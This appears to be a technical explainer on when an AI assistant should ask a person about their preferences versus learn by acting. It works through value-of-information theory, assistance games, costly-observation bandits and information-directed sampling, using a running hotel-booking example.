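# Acting to learn versus asking to learn when an agent is uncertain what people want

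## What does it mean to learn people's objectives by acting or by asking?

An artificial agent that works for someone usually starts without fully knowing what that person wants. It can learn more by asking the person, or by acting and observing what happens. Both methods can have drawbacks. Research on the choice between them draws on decision theory, which studies rational choice under uncertainty, and on machine learning and robotics, where the person's wishes are often the part of the problem that nobody has managed to specify.

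*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through a simple example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a software assistant, has to decide whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob does not know how much Alice would value the booking. It treats every value between −40 and 60 as equally likely, so the average is 10, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Rob can book at once, do nothing, or propose the booking and wait for Alice's decision. It could also ask something broader, such as whether she cares more about price or location when she travels.

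The *objective* is what Alice wants. Formally, it is a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens. The function has an unknown parameter θ, and the agent holds a probability distribution over its values. A *query* asks a person a question whose answer carries information about the objective. The *query price* is the total loss from asking, measured in the same units as the reward. It includes Alice's time and attention, the interruption, and the delay, during which the room may sell out. *Deference* means proposing an action, waiting for the person's decision and abiding by it. A proposal is therefore a very narrow query. Alice's yes or no decides whether Rob books this hotel, but Rob may learn little from it about the next one. Her answer to a question about price and location could guide many bookings and still leave Rob unsure about this hotel.

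A *trial action* is an action in the world that the agent takes at least partly to learn from the result. Rob takes one when it books the hotel for a first trip and then notes whether Alice leaves early or asks for the same place again. If she says or shows, unprompted, that the booking was wrong, that is a *correction*. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction in the building game Minecraft. The assistant built the walls of a house too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant worked out the intended height and broke the others.

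The value of a lesson depends on how often the agent can use it. The *horizon* is the number of future decisions in which the agent can use what it learns now, and *regret* is the reward lost over that horizon compared with always taking the best action. Suppose the hotel is really worth −20 to Alice and doing nothing is the best alternative. If Rob books it on five trips, the regret is 100; if he books it once, notices her displeasure and stops, the regret is 20. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) applies a related measure to a person and an assistant who play many rounds together. In that model, the person's preferences may change between rounds, as long as the changes do not depend on how the game goes.

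The simplest setting in which an agent can learn by acting is the *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. The agent chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value, and each choice earns reward and may also teach the agent about the options. In the textbook version, the agent sees how much reward each choice earned. An assistant often can't see this. Rob, for example, cannot observe how much Alice enjoys a hotel and has to infer it from her behaviour. The person may not know which options are good either. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning this.

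### When uncertainty about the objective changes nothing

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, an agent that is unsure of the objective behaves no more cautiously than one that is sure, as long as nothing it can observe gives it information about the reward. The agent moves between states by its actions and collects rewards, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ.

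In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a short proof. Fix a policy π, meaning a rule that selects an action in each state. Write $R$ for the list of rewards, one per state, and $T^{\pi}$ for the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under that policy. The long-run value of the policy is then

$$V^{\pi}(R) = (I - \gamma T^{\pi})^{-1} R .$$

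The matrix in front of $R$ does not depend on the rewards, so value is a linear function of them, and the expected value of a policy equals its value under the expected rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}[V^{\pi}(R)] = (I - \gamma T^{\pi})^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[R] .$$

Two agents with the same average reward function therefore rank all policies alike, however different their doubts. If Rob has no means of consulting Alice or observing her, it should book, because 10 is more than 0, and it should do exactly the same if the possible values ran only from 9 to 11. The 40% chance that she would rather not have the room makes no difference beyond its effect on the average. (If Alice minds a bad night more than she enjoys a good one, the reward numbers already include that.)

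*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this equivalence depends on the agent being unable to learn more about its reward. Once a person can object, answer or press an off switch, the agent has a reason to keep track of its whole distribution over possible rewards, not just the average.

A single observation of behaviour can be enough. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a person and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot can make 50 of each item, or 90 of one. With no information, its average θ is one half, so it makes the mixed batch, which has an expected value of 50, compared with 45 for either single-item batch.

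The robot could first watch the person make two items. The person makes two staples if θ is below one third, one of each item if θ is in the middle third, and two paperclips otherwise. After seeing two staples, the robot lowers its average θ to one sixth. Ninety staples are then worth 75 in expectation and the mixed batch is still worth 50, so the robot switches to staples. After seeing two paperclips, it switches to ninety paperclips, and after seeing one of each, it keeps to the mixed batch. Averaged over the three equally likely observations, its expected reward from the batch rises from 50 to about 66.7. The robot still acts as though its average θ were the true value, but that average now reflects what it saw the person make.

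### The value of information

The difference between those two figures, about 16.7, is the *value of information*: the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it. A theorem that most philosophers know from I. J. Good's three-page note of 1967 establishes that this quantity is never negative when the observation is free. Let $a$ range over the available actions, $U(a)$ be the utility of an action, and $E$ range over the possible results of the observation, exactly one of which will occur. Then

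$$\sum_{E} p(E)\,\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid E] \;\geq\; \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)] .$$

On the left, the agent observes first and then picks the best action for each result, while on the right it picks one action now. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs the proof by writing both sides as sums over the possible results, with the same action in every term on the right. An agent that may pick a different action for each term can always use that same action throughout, so its sum cannot be smaller. The two sides are equal if some action would be best whatever the result, and otherwise the left side is larger. An observation therefore has value only if it could change what the agent does.

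In the hotel case, the observation is Alice's response to the proposal. With probability 0.6 the booking is worth at least 0 to her and she approves it, and the average value in those cases is 30. With probability 0.4 she rejects it and Rob does nothing. Proposing is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, against 10 for booking outright, so the value of information is 8. All of this gain comes from avoiding the bookings Alice would reject, which have an average value of −20. The gain is smaller when Rob is more confident that Alice wants the booking. If his range runs from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and proposing is worth 40.5.

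Several people discovered the result independently. Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell traces earlier versions of the argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, and L. J. Savage's 1954 book. He also notes that Good acknowledged Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 treatment of the value of sampling. Neth lists Ronald Howard's 1966 work among the similar proofs.

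Of the theorem's conditions, the requirement that learning be free bears most directly on acting and asking. As Neth explains, free learning changes only the agent's probabilities and leaves its options and utility function as they were. A query with a price fails this condition, but the agent can account for the price and ask when the value of the information exceeds it. In the hotel case, the question is worth asking at any price below 8. A trial action departs further from the theorem. Booking the hotel spends money, uses up the night and may close off other rooms, so the agent faces a different set of options afterward. Even a question without a price can fail the condition if, as Neth remarks, Rob's proposal changes what Alice wants.

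The agent must also maximise expected utility, and it must be certain that it will update by conditionalisation, which means replacing its old probability for each claim with the probability of that claim given what it has learned. Neth doubts that AI agents will reliably satisfy either requirement. A deferring agent must also follow the answer it hears even if it suspects a mistake, whereas the theorem covers an agent that chooses freely after hearing an answer.

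### Assistance games

The value-of-information theorem concerns one chooser and one observation. When the information comes from a person with a stake in the outcome, the model should also include that person's choices. An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and a machine share the person's reward function, but only the person knows it. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the idea to Fern and colleagues, who called it a hidden-goal Markov decision process in 2014, and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called their version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. On the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as the simplest base case of an assistance game, with one person, one robot and a fixed objective.

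The name used in the 2016 paper refers to inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using that method alone. First, a robot that adopted the reward function of a person who wants coffee would want coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes the person acts efficiently, as if no robot were present, which rules out actions meant to teach the robot.

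Their game starts with an initial state of the world and a value of θ, drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. Only the person sees θ. At each step, the person and the robot each choose an action, and each observes the other's action. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ, and the world moves to a new state. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

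Because the person and the robot share the same reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot by learning, so the designer need not add either as a separate goal. In the office-supply example, if θ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. In the optimal solution, the person instead makes one of each and earns 1.00, because the robot then produces the mixed batch, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. Fern and colleagues had treated the person as part of the environment, which leaves out any incentive to give up 0.02 to teach the robot.

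The same structure treats asking, watching and acting alike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot learning to make coffee. The person explains the steps and shows where the spare supplies are, while the robot asks what a button is for and tries making a cup, even if the first results are undrinkable. All of these are actions in the game. The authors prove that an optimal robot can choose its actions using only the current state of the world and its belief about θ, so it needs no separate rule for when to stop acting and start asking.

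A robot can ask questions only if its designer includes asking among its possible actions. The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues could only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, so it could not ask which of more than 10^400 possible structures the player wanted to build. It had to learn by watching the player, including how the player responded to its mistakes. The assistant still reduced the average number of placing and breaking actions that a model of a human player needed in simulation from 200 to 158, and real players also needed significantly fewer.

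### What the choice turns on

If the person's way of responding is held fixed, finding the robot's best policy becomes a planning problem for a single agent, and the value of any move has two parts. With $s$ for the state of the world, $b$ for the robot's belief about θ, and $s'$ and $b'$ for the state and belief after the move, the value of move $a$ is

$$Q(s,b,a) = \mathbb{E}_{b}[R(s,a;\theta)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s',b')] ,$$

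where $V$ is the value of continuing as well as possible from there. A query and a trial action enter this formula in different places.

Asking reduces the immediate reward because a query burdens the person and earns nothing by itself, whereas a trial action that turns out well may earn reward while Rob learns from it. The quality of the answer determines how far $b'$ improves on $b$. A vague or mistaken reply may teach Rob less than the person's reaction to a finished piece of work, while a precise one may settle what many trials would leave open. The horizon determines the weight of the second term. For a single booking Rob can use the answer only once, but over fifty trips even a burdensome question about Alice's tastes can be worth asking. Reversibility concerns $s'$. A query usually leaves the world much as it was, apart from the delay. A trial does too if Rob can cancel the hotel without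 charge, but a non-refundable booking leaves Alice with fewer options however much Rob has learned from it.

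## What can a trial action reveal about what someone wants?

The value of a trial action depends on what the agent observes afterward. Suppose Rob books a hotel for one of Alice's trips. Rob may find out that the hotel is a forty-minute drive from her meeting, which is a fact about how the world works. If Alice's employer sends Rob a score for every stay, and the score measures what she cares about, Rob sees the reward directly. Without a score, Rob may still see a reaction, such as Alice leaving early. Rob may also hear nothing about the stay.

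Bayes' rule gives a test for whether an observation bears on the objective. If Rob takes action $a$ and observes $o$, then

$$p(\theta \mid a, o) = \frac{p(o \mid a, \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(o \mid a, \theta')\,p(\theta')} .$$

Rob's beliefs about the objective do not change when $o$ is equally likely under every θ. The drive takes forty minutes whether Alice loves the hotel or hates it, but she is more likely to leave early if she hates it. A trial can therefore replace a question only if its outcome, or the person's reaction to it, is more likely under some objectives than under others. Rob can use the length of the drive once it knows that Alice wants a short journey, but it cannot learn from that length that she wants one.

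In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error from numerical rewards, and researchers usually assume that it sees the reward for every action. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this assumption fails. When a human supervisor who supplies the rewards leaves, the agent stops receiving them, although the task is the same and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. How often rewards are missing depends on the job. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a search engine, which can treat users' clicks as accurate enough feedback, with a content moderation system, which has to pay people to judge whether a message broke the rules.

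### Paying to see the reward

Active reinforcement learning puts a price on seeing the reward. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared at a workshop in 2016, begin with a bandit problem. In each of $n$ rounds, the agent chooses an option and decides whether to pay $c$ to see what it earned. The reward counts either way: Alice has the bad night whether or not Rob pays to hear about it. The regret is

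$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^{*} - R_t + c\,Q_t\right)\right],$$

where $\mu^{*}$ is the average reward of the best option, $R_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays in that round and 0 otherwise.

In this model the agent needs both a trial and a query to learn. Rob cannot ask about a hotel until Alice has stayed there, and it learns nothing from a stay it does not ask about. So Rob should book a hotel it thinks is second-best only if it will then ask how the stay went.

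In the worst case, the price makes regret over $n$ rounds grow in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, rather than $n^{1/2}$ as in an ordinary bandit problem. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000.

The reason is that options that are almost equally good are hard to tell apart. Let Δ be the gap between the average rewards of two options. Because individual rewards vary at random, telling the options apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations. In an ordinary bandit problem, each wrong choice loses only Δ, so learning which option is better loses about $\Delta \times 1/\Delta^2 = 1/\Delta$. Committing to the wrong option at the start loses $n\Delta$. These two losses are equal when $\Delta = n^{-1/2}$, which is the hardest case, and the regret is then about $n^{1/2}$. If every observation reduces the total reward by $c$, learning which option is better loses about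 $c/\Delta^2$ instead. This equals $n\Delta$ when $\Delta = (c/n)^{1/3}$, and the regret is then about $c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$.

Tucker and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on that order of growth in the worst case. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) extends a similar earlier lower bound to problems in which the circumstances change from round to round. Learning is still worthwhile over a long horizon, because the regret per round shrinks toward zero. At the hardest gap, the agent needs about $(n/c)^{2/3}$ observations. With a million rounds and a price of 1, it observes in roughly one round out of a hundred.

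*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of two cheap medical treatments, where having doctors evaluate the result costs £5,000 for each additional patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. At some point another evaluation is not worth £5,000, but an ordinary bandit model cannot identify that point because it leaves out the price of evaluation.

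### When to start paying and when to stop

With a known horizon and a fixed set of options, an agent that gives up some reward for each observation should make all its observations at the start and then stop for good. Krueger and colleagues reason that an agent that does not observe in one round enters the next with the same information and one fewer round in which to use anything new, so observing is still not worthwhile.

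Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) proved in *The Price of Knowledge* that considering only such plans does not raise the lowest achievable expected regret. For any policy that pays at scattered moments, a second policy can run all the paid rounds first, in their original order, then choose at random one of the actions the first policy would have taken in its unpaid rounds and repeat it until the end. The agent learns the same things from the paid rounds, and the randomly chosen action has the same expected reward as the average of the unpaid rounds, so the expected regret is no higher.

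The proof of Schur and colleagues assumes that average rewards stay fixed and that the agent learns nothing from rounds it doesn't ask about. Both assumptions may be false for an assistant. If Alice complains unprompted, Rob learns from stays it did not ask about, and it may then have a reason to start asking again. If her trips differ, it may be worth asking about an unusual one even after Rob has stopped asking about the routine ones.

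Tucker and colleagues tested an algorithm for making choices in varying circumstances on records from Yahoo's front page, where the task is to choose an article for each visitor. The algorithm pays for feedback when an observation would lower its upper limit on future losses by more than the observation's price. It did as well as a linear model fitted to all the data in advance, which never paid for feedback.

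An agent that considers only the next observation tends to stop testing too early. Suppose a good night is worth 1 and a bad night 0, and Rob knows that Alice's usual hotel gives her a good night 70% of the time. Rob knows nothing about a new hotel, so it treats every success rate as equally likely, with an average of 50%. One good report would raise that average to only 67%, so a single report cannot change Rob's choice and has no value by itself. Two good reports would raise it to 75%. Rob could try the new hotel once, try it again only if the first stay went well, and switch for good if both stays went well. If each report takes 0.5 off the total, this plan gains about 0.67 in expectation over the next 100 trips, after subtracting for the reports and the expected loss on the trial nights.

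Calculating the best plan exactly soon becomes impractical. For options that either succeed or fail, Krueger and colleagues note that the number of situations to consider grows as $n^{2K}$, where $n$ is the number of rounds and $K$ the number of options. With three options and 100 rounds, that is about a trillion. Their shortcut is to estimate how many paid observations in a row would bring the second-best option level with the best, and to pay only while the total price of those observations is below a set multiple of the expected loss from committing now. In their simulations, this rule never quite beat the best competitor but was more robust to changes in price. Tucker and colleagues tested the rule and found that it committed early, often to the wrong option. Such mistakes lost little reward over short horizons but more over long ones.

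Common exploration methods do not solve the problem. An optimistic agent assumes that each uncertain option is as good as the evidence allows and plans as if that were true. In an ordinary bandit problem, this leads it to try uncertain options and see the results. But an agent that plans as if it already knew the rewards has no reason to give up $c$ to observe them, so, as Schulze and Evans point out, it never does. An agent that learns the value of each action from experience also learns not to observe rewards, because any action earns exactly $c$ less when it does. Optimism can still help to choose which option to try, as in some of the algorithms of Tucker and colleagues, but a separate rule has to decide when to observe the reward.

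Small rewards for staying ignorant make learning harder. One test environment in *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the agent a small reward whenever it avoids actions that would let it see the main reward. An agent that settles for these small rewards too soon never learns how to collect the large reward.

### What the agent can learn without paying

In problems with a sequence of decisions, the agent gives something up each time it asks to see a reward, but it always sees where its actions lead. Krueger and colleagues observe that the best agent will sometimes explore where its actions lead first, so that it knows which rewards are worth asking about. Some states are unavoidable, like the opening position in chess. If every route to Alice's meeting passes through the same airport, learning how she feels about that airport can't change what Rob books, so asking about it has no value for that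 decision.

Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small environments. In Late Fork, a series of forced moves leads to one choice at the end, so only the rewards at that choice are worth the penalty for observing them. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and forced moves follow on each branch. Every reward on a branch affects which branch is better, so all of them are worth observing.

An agent can work out such differences by simulating possible futures, including those in which it makes queries. Schulze and Evans first adapted an existing planning program to do this, but it made far too few queries. The program estimated what would happen later in each simulated future using a simple rule trained only on real queries. Simulated queries therefore appeared useless, so the program rarely made real ones, which left little data for training the rule.

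Their improved version also lets the rule learn within each simulation. They tested both versions on two options with success rates of 20% and 80% and a query price of 0.5. With horizons longer than 15 rounds, the improved version earned nearly as much as an agent that knew the better option from the start but paid for up to three queries. The original's earnings stayed closer to those from choosing at random.

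This kind of planning needs a lot of computation. On 25 random environments with five states each, the improved program earned 60.2 on average, compared with 55.7 for a rule that asks for feedback the first few times it takes each action in each state. On the largest Early Fork problem, with 50 repetitions, the program earned 32.9 and the simple rule earned 42.9. The program had far more possible futures to consider there but ran the same number of simulations.

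### When the agent never sees the reward

An agent can never observe some rewards, however many times it acts. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of an agent that can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest. It can never observe the result of going left. An optimistic agent would keep going left forever, because no attempt reduces its uncertainty. Their algorithm tries for long enough to establish whether it can observe the reward. When it can't, it assumes the worst, so the agent takes the gold. The agent avoids the snake but gives up the treasure if it is there. If it could ask someone who knew what was on the left, one answer would resolve its uncertainty.

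Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study the bandit alignment problem, in which an agent never sees the reward but can ask a person about it. In hotel terms, hotel $a$ provides a lively evening with probability $\phi_a$ and a quiet one otherwise. A lively evening there is worth $\theta_a$ to Alice and a quiet one $1-\theta_a$, where $\theta_a$ is between 0 and 1. Rob sees which kind of evening it was but not what it was worth to her. Instead of booking a hotel, Rob can use a round to ask Alice about one. She answers yes with probability $\theta_a$, so a single answer is unreliable, and the round counts as a reward of −1. At the start, Rob treats all values of $\phi_a$ and $\theta_a$ as equally likely.

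The expected reward from hotel $a$ is

$$\phi_a\theta_a + (1-\phi_a)(1-\theta_a) .$$

In this problem, trials alone don't help Rob choose a hotel. Until Rob has asked about a hotel, its average $\theta_a$ is one half, so the expected reward is one half whatever $\phi_a$ is. Rob could send Alice to every hotel a thousand times, learn precisely how often each is lively, and still have no reason to prefer one. Questions alone don't help either, because if Rob knows $\theta_a$ but nothing about $\phi_a$, the expected reward is again one half. Rob needs both trials and questions. For example, if it learns that a hotel is lively 90% of the time and that a lively evening there is worth 0.8 to Alice, the expected reward is 0.74.

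*Thompson sampling* is a standard way to explore in bandit problems. The agent draws one possible version of the problem at random from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that version were true. It tries each option about as often as it believes that option to be the best. In the bandit alignment problem, a Thompson sampling agent never asks a question, because it chooses each action as if it already knew the answers. Whatever values it draws, every hotel has an expected reward of at least 0 and every question earns −1, so no question is ever the best action. The agent therefore learns nothing about θ, and its expected reward is one half in every round, while the best hotel is worth more on average. It loses the same amount per round, so its regret grows in proportion to the horizon $T$.

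Asking at fixed intervals also gives regret proportional to $T$, for a different reason. If the agent asks once every hundred rounds, it loses at least $T/100$ in total. Early answers may be worth this loss, but the agent keeps asking even when the answers can no longer change its choice by much.

Exploring for a fixed period and then committing to one option also fails. However long the period is, the agent may settle on the wrong option and then lose reward in every later round. Jeon and Van Roy compare this to how companies train AI models on human feedback before release and then deploy them without further exploration.

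Jeon and Van Roy's criticism applies to an agent that stops learning at a fixed point and then stays in use indefinitely. It doesn't contradict the finding that an agent should ask first and then stop for good, because there exploration can become longer as the horizon grows. Tucker and colleagues analyse a rule that requests a number of observations proportional to $(T/c)^{2/3}$ and then stops requesting them, and its regret grows only as $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The same approach works in the bandit alignment problem if the agent knows $T$. With about $T^{2/3}$ trials and $T^{2/3}$ questions for each hotel, its estimates are off by about $T^{-1/3}$. Exploration and later mistakes then each add regret on the order of $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

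*Information-directed sampling*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014, weighs the loss from each action against what the agent expects to learn. In each round the agent chooses the action probabilities π that minimise

$$\Gamma_t(\pi) = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R^{*}-R_{t+1}\mid H_t]\right)^2}{I_t(\theta,\phi;\,A_t,O_{t+1})} .$$

The numerator is the square of the expected loss compared with the best option, given the history $H_t$. The denominator measures how much the next action and observation should reduce the agent's uncertainty about θ and φ.

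Suppose the best hotel is worth 0.8 on average, and Rob has booked a certain hotel 250 times without asking about it. Rob prefers the action with the lower ratio of squared expected loss to information gained. Another booking has an expected loss of 0.3 and yields about 0.002 units of information, a ratio of about 45. A first question has an expected loss of 1.8 but yields about 0.19 units, a ratio of about 17, so Rob prefers to ask. After 25 answers, another question would yield only about 0.018 units, a ratio of about 180, so Rob would go back to booking. Rob needs no fixed timetable for asking, because questions become less attractive as it learns.

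Jeon and Van Roy prove that this method's regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. In simulations with 16 options, averaged over ten random problems, it grew roughly as $T^{1/2}$. This is consistent with the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound for paid observations because that bound concerns the hardest problems, not the average over random ones. Agents that explored for 3,200 or 16,000 rounds, enough to take each action 100 or 500 times, still missed the best option in a significant number of cases.

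One weakness of the ratio is that it counts all information about θ and φ, including information that could not change the agent's choice. In an environment like Late Fork, this could lead the agent to ask about forced moves. Schulze and Evans instead value information by its effect on the best policy, which is closer to the definition of the value of information but harder to compute.

### When the assistant does see the reward

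In each round of the model in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the person sees the current preference and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds. Both then see the reward for their two actions, but the assistant never sees what a different response would have earned.

In this model, the person's action serves as a signal, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. It learns by trial which response to each signal earns the most reward. Coordinating is difficult because there are so many possible joint policies. A joint policy combines a rule for what the person does given each preference with a rule for how the assistant responds to each action. With ten possible preferences and ten actions each for the person and the assistant, there are 10^20 joint policies.

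The main result is a pair of efficient algorithms, one for the person and one for the assistant. Over a long horizon of $T$ rounds, together they earn at least a fraction $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed joint policy would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows as $T^{3/4}$. This guarantee is weaker than Jeon and Van Roy's, which compares the agent with all of the best reward. The pair could meet it and still lose more than a third of the achievable reward in every round.

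The fraction comes from diminishing returns in the assistant's policy. The policy works like a menu that lists the assistant's response to each action the person might take, and the person picks the entry that best suits their current preference. Adding an entry to a short menu helps more than adding it to a long one, and for problems with this kind of diminishing return, efficient algorithms can reach $1-1/e$ of the best value. There is also a proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

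The $T^{3/4}$ rate arises because the assistant must adjust each time the person's algorithm changes its policy, which happens about $T^{1/2}$ times. An assistant that adjusts to $p$ changes by trial and error loses about $(Tp)^{1/2}$, and setting $p = T^{1/2}$ gives $T^{3/4}$.

The shortfall drops to about $T^{1/2}$ if the two agree on a code beforehand. The person then announces each change through a sequence of actions, and the assistant decodes it and switches at once, without exploring. Over 100 million rounds, the shortfall is about 10,000 with a code and 1,000,000 without one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The assistant therefore learns much faster from being told than from trial and error, even when it sees every reward. It is still unknown whether a pair without a code can do as well.

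Seeing the reward removes the problem that made Thompson sampling fail, because the assistant can now learn from every trial how well it served the person. The assistant in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* needs to know little more than its own possible actions and the rewards it receives. For a real assistant, however, someone would have to measure those rewards, and if that means asking the person after each action, the burden of answering queries returns. The paper's guarantee also requires the person to follow the algorithm designed for them, which few users would do.

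### What a reaction can reveal

Most assistants see what people do next, which is only partial evidence of the true reward. The Minecraft player's correction was informative because it was much more likely under some building plans than others. Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose Rob thinks there is a 40% chance that Alice dislikes a hotel, and that she complains after 30% of stays at a hotel she dislikes and never otherwise. One stay without a complaint lowers the 40% to about 32%. If Rob asked and her answer was right 90% of the time, hearing that she liked the hotel would lower the 40% to about 7%. About six stays without a complaint would have the same effect. If Alice never complains about anything, her silence wouldn't change the estimate, however many times she stayed.

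How much a person's choices reveal also depends on how they choose. In Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit problem, the robot can learn which option is best only from the person's actions. For regret to grow no faster than logarithmically over time, those actions must eventually provide almost all the information needed to identify the best option. A person who is still learning what they like cannot provide that information unless the two together try every option often enough.

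*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that an observer who knows only that such a learner's average regret shrinks toward zero can generally infer only the preferred action in each state. To recover the rest of the learner's preferences, the observer needs choices that also reflect how good the other options are, as when the learner picks better options more often but not always. If Alice keeps returning to one hotel, Rob can infer that he should book it again, but not which hotel she would want if that one were full. He could find that out by asking her.

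## When is trying something better value than asking about it?

Suppose Rob can learn the same thing about Alice in two ways: it can try an option and watch how she reacts, or it can ask her first. To compare them, Rob has to put both in units of reward over the whole horizon of $N$ rounds. Let $b$ be Rob's belief about θ, $R(a;\theta)$ the reward from action $a$ in one round, $o$ what Rob observes after a trial, $y$ Alice's answer and $c$ the query price. The values of acting without learning, of trying and then adapting, and of asking and then acting are

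$$V_{\text{act}} = N\,\max_a \mathbb{E}_b[R(a;\theta)],$$

$$V_{\text{try}} = \max_a \left\{ \mathbb{E}_b[R(a;\theta)] + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_o\!\left[\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[R(a';\theta)\mid a,o]\right] \right\},$$

$$V_{\text{ask}} = N\,\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta)\mid y]\right] - c .$$

An agent that acts without learning picks the action with the best average and repeats it. An agent that tries makes its first choice before learning anything and the other $N-1$ using what it saw. An agent that asks can use the answer in all $N$ rounds but loses $c$. In the formulas, every round offers the same options, so the harm from a bad trial ends with the round.

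By the value-of-information theorem, trying is never worse than acting without learning. With a single round left, the two are the same.

Suppose Rob could put Alice on the first flight of the day whenever she travels. Leaving her flights as they are is worth 0. An early flight is worth 10 per trip if she likes it and −20 if she doesn't, and Rob thinks she will like it with probability 0.7. He would learn whether she does from her reaction to one early flight.

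### A single decision

If Alice has only one trip left, booking the early flight is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If Rob asks and she answers truthfully, it books only after a yes, which is worth 0.7 × 10 − $c$ = 7 − $c$. Asking is therefore better when $c$ is below 6, the expected loss it avoids from a 0.3 probability of a trip worth −20.

More generally, let $p$ be the probability that she likes the option, $g$ the gain if she does and $l$ the loss if she doesn't. A truthful answer is then worth

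$$\min\{\,p\,g,\;(1-p)\,l\,\}.$$

The answer's value comes from preventing a loss if Rob would otherwise book, or from allowing a gain if it would otherwise leave the flights alone. The answer is worth 1 at $p$ = 0.95 and 4 at $p$ = 0.4. Its value peaks at about 6.7 when $p$ = 2/3, where booking and not booking are equally good on average. At $p$ = 0.5, Rob is most unsure what Alice will say, but the answer is worth only 5.

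An agent's uncertainty alone therefore doesn't determine whether it should ask. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this argument against a common design for language-model assistants, in which the assistant asks whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold. The best threshold depends on the task and on how much a question burdens the user, so a designer has to find it again whenever either changes.

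Their alternative has the language model assign probabilities to the user's possible goals and predict the answers to several candidate questions. For each question, the program calculates the value of information and subtracts $c$. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive. Acting ends the exchange, so the assistant acts only once and never learns from the result.

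In one test, the assistant could earn a reward of 1 for guessing an animal or 10 for diagnosing an illness from a patient's answers. With the same penalty per question, it asked more questions about the illness. Across several tasks and two language models, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

The method did worse when the penalty for each question was high. On the combined guessing and diagnosis task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, while the best alternative scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the 0 scored by an assistant that never asked. With correct probabilities, the method could not do worse on average than never asking, because it would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the penalty. The shortfall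 therefore points to errors in the model's probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found less accurate for illnesses than for animals.

### Repeated decisions

Now suppose Alice will make $N$ trips. If Rob asks first, it expects 7 from every trip and loses $c$ once for asking, for a total of $7N - c$. If it tries an early flight first, it expects 1 from that trip and 7 from each later one, for a total of $1 + 7(N-1) = 7N - 6$. The difference is $6 - c$, whatever the number of trips.

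The number of later trips doesn't affect which method is better, because Rob ends up knowing the same thing either way. The methods differ only in what Rob gives up to learn it, and Rob gives that up once. This also holds if Rob discounts later trips. Rob can therefore choose without knowing how often Alice will travel, by comparing the loss from asking with the expected loss from the first trial.

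A longer horizon makes it more important to learn, whether by trying or by asking. Over 50 trips, an agent that books early flights regardless of Alice's reactions expects a total of 50, while one that tries and adapts expects 344. If asking a question took 40 off the total, it would still be worthwhile for an agent that had no other way to learn, because its expected total would rise from 50 to 310. But it would be a mistake for Rob to ask, because Rob can expect 344 by trying.

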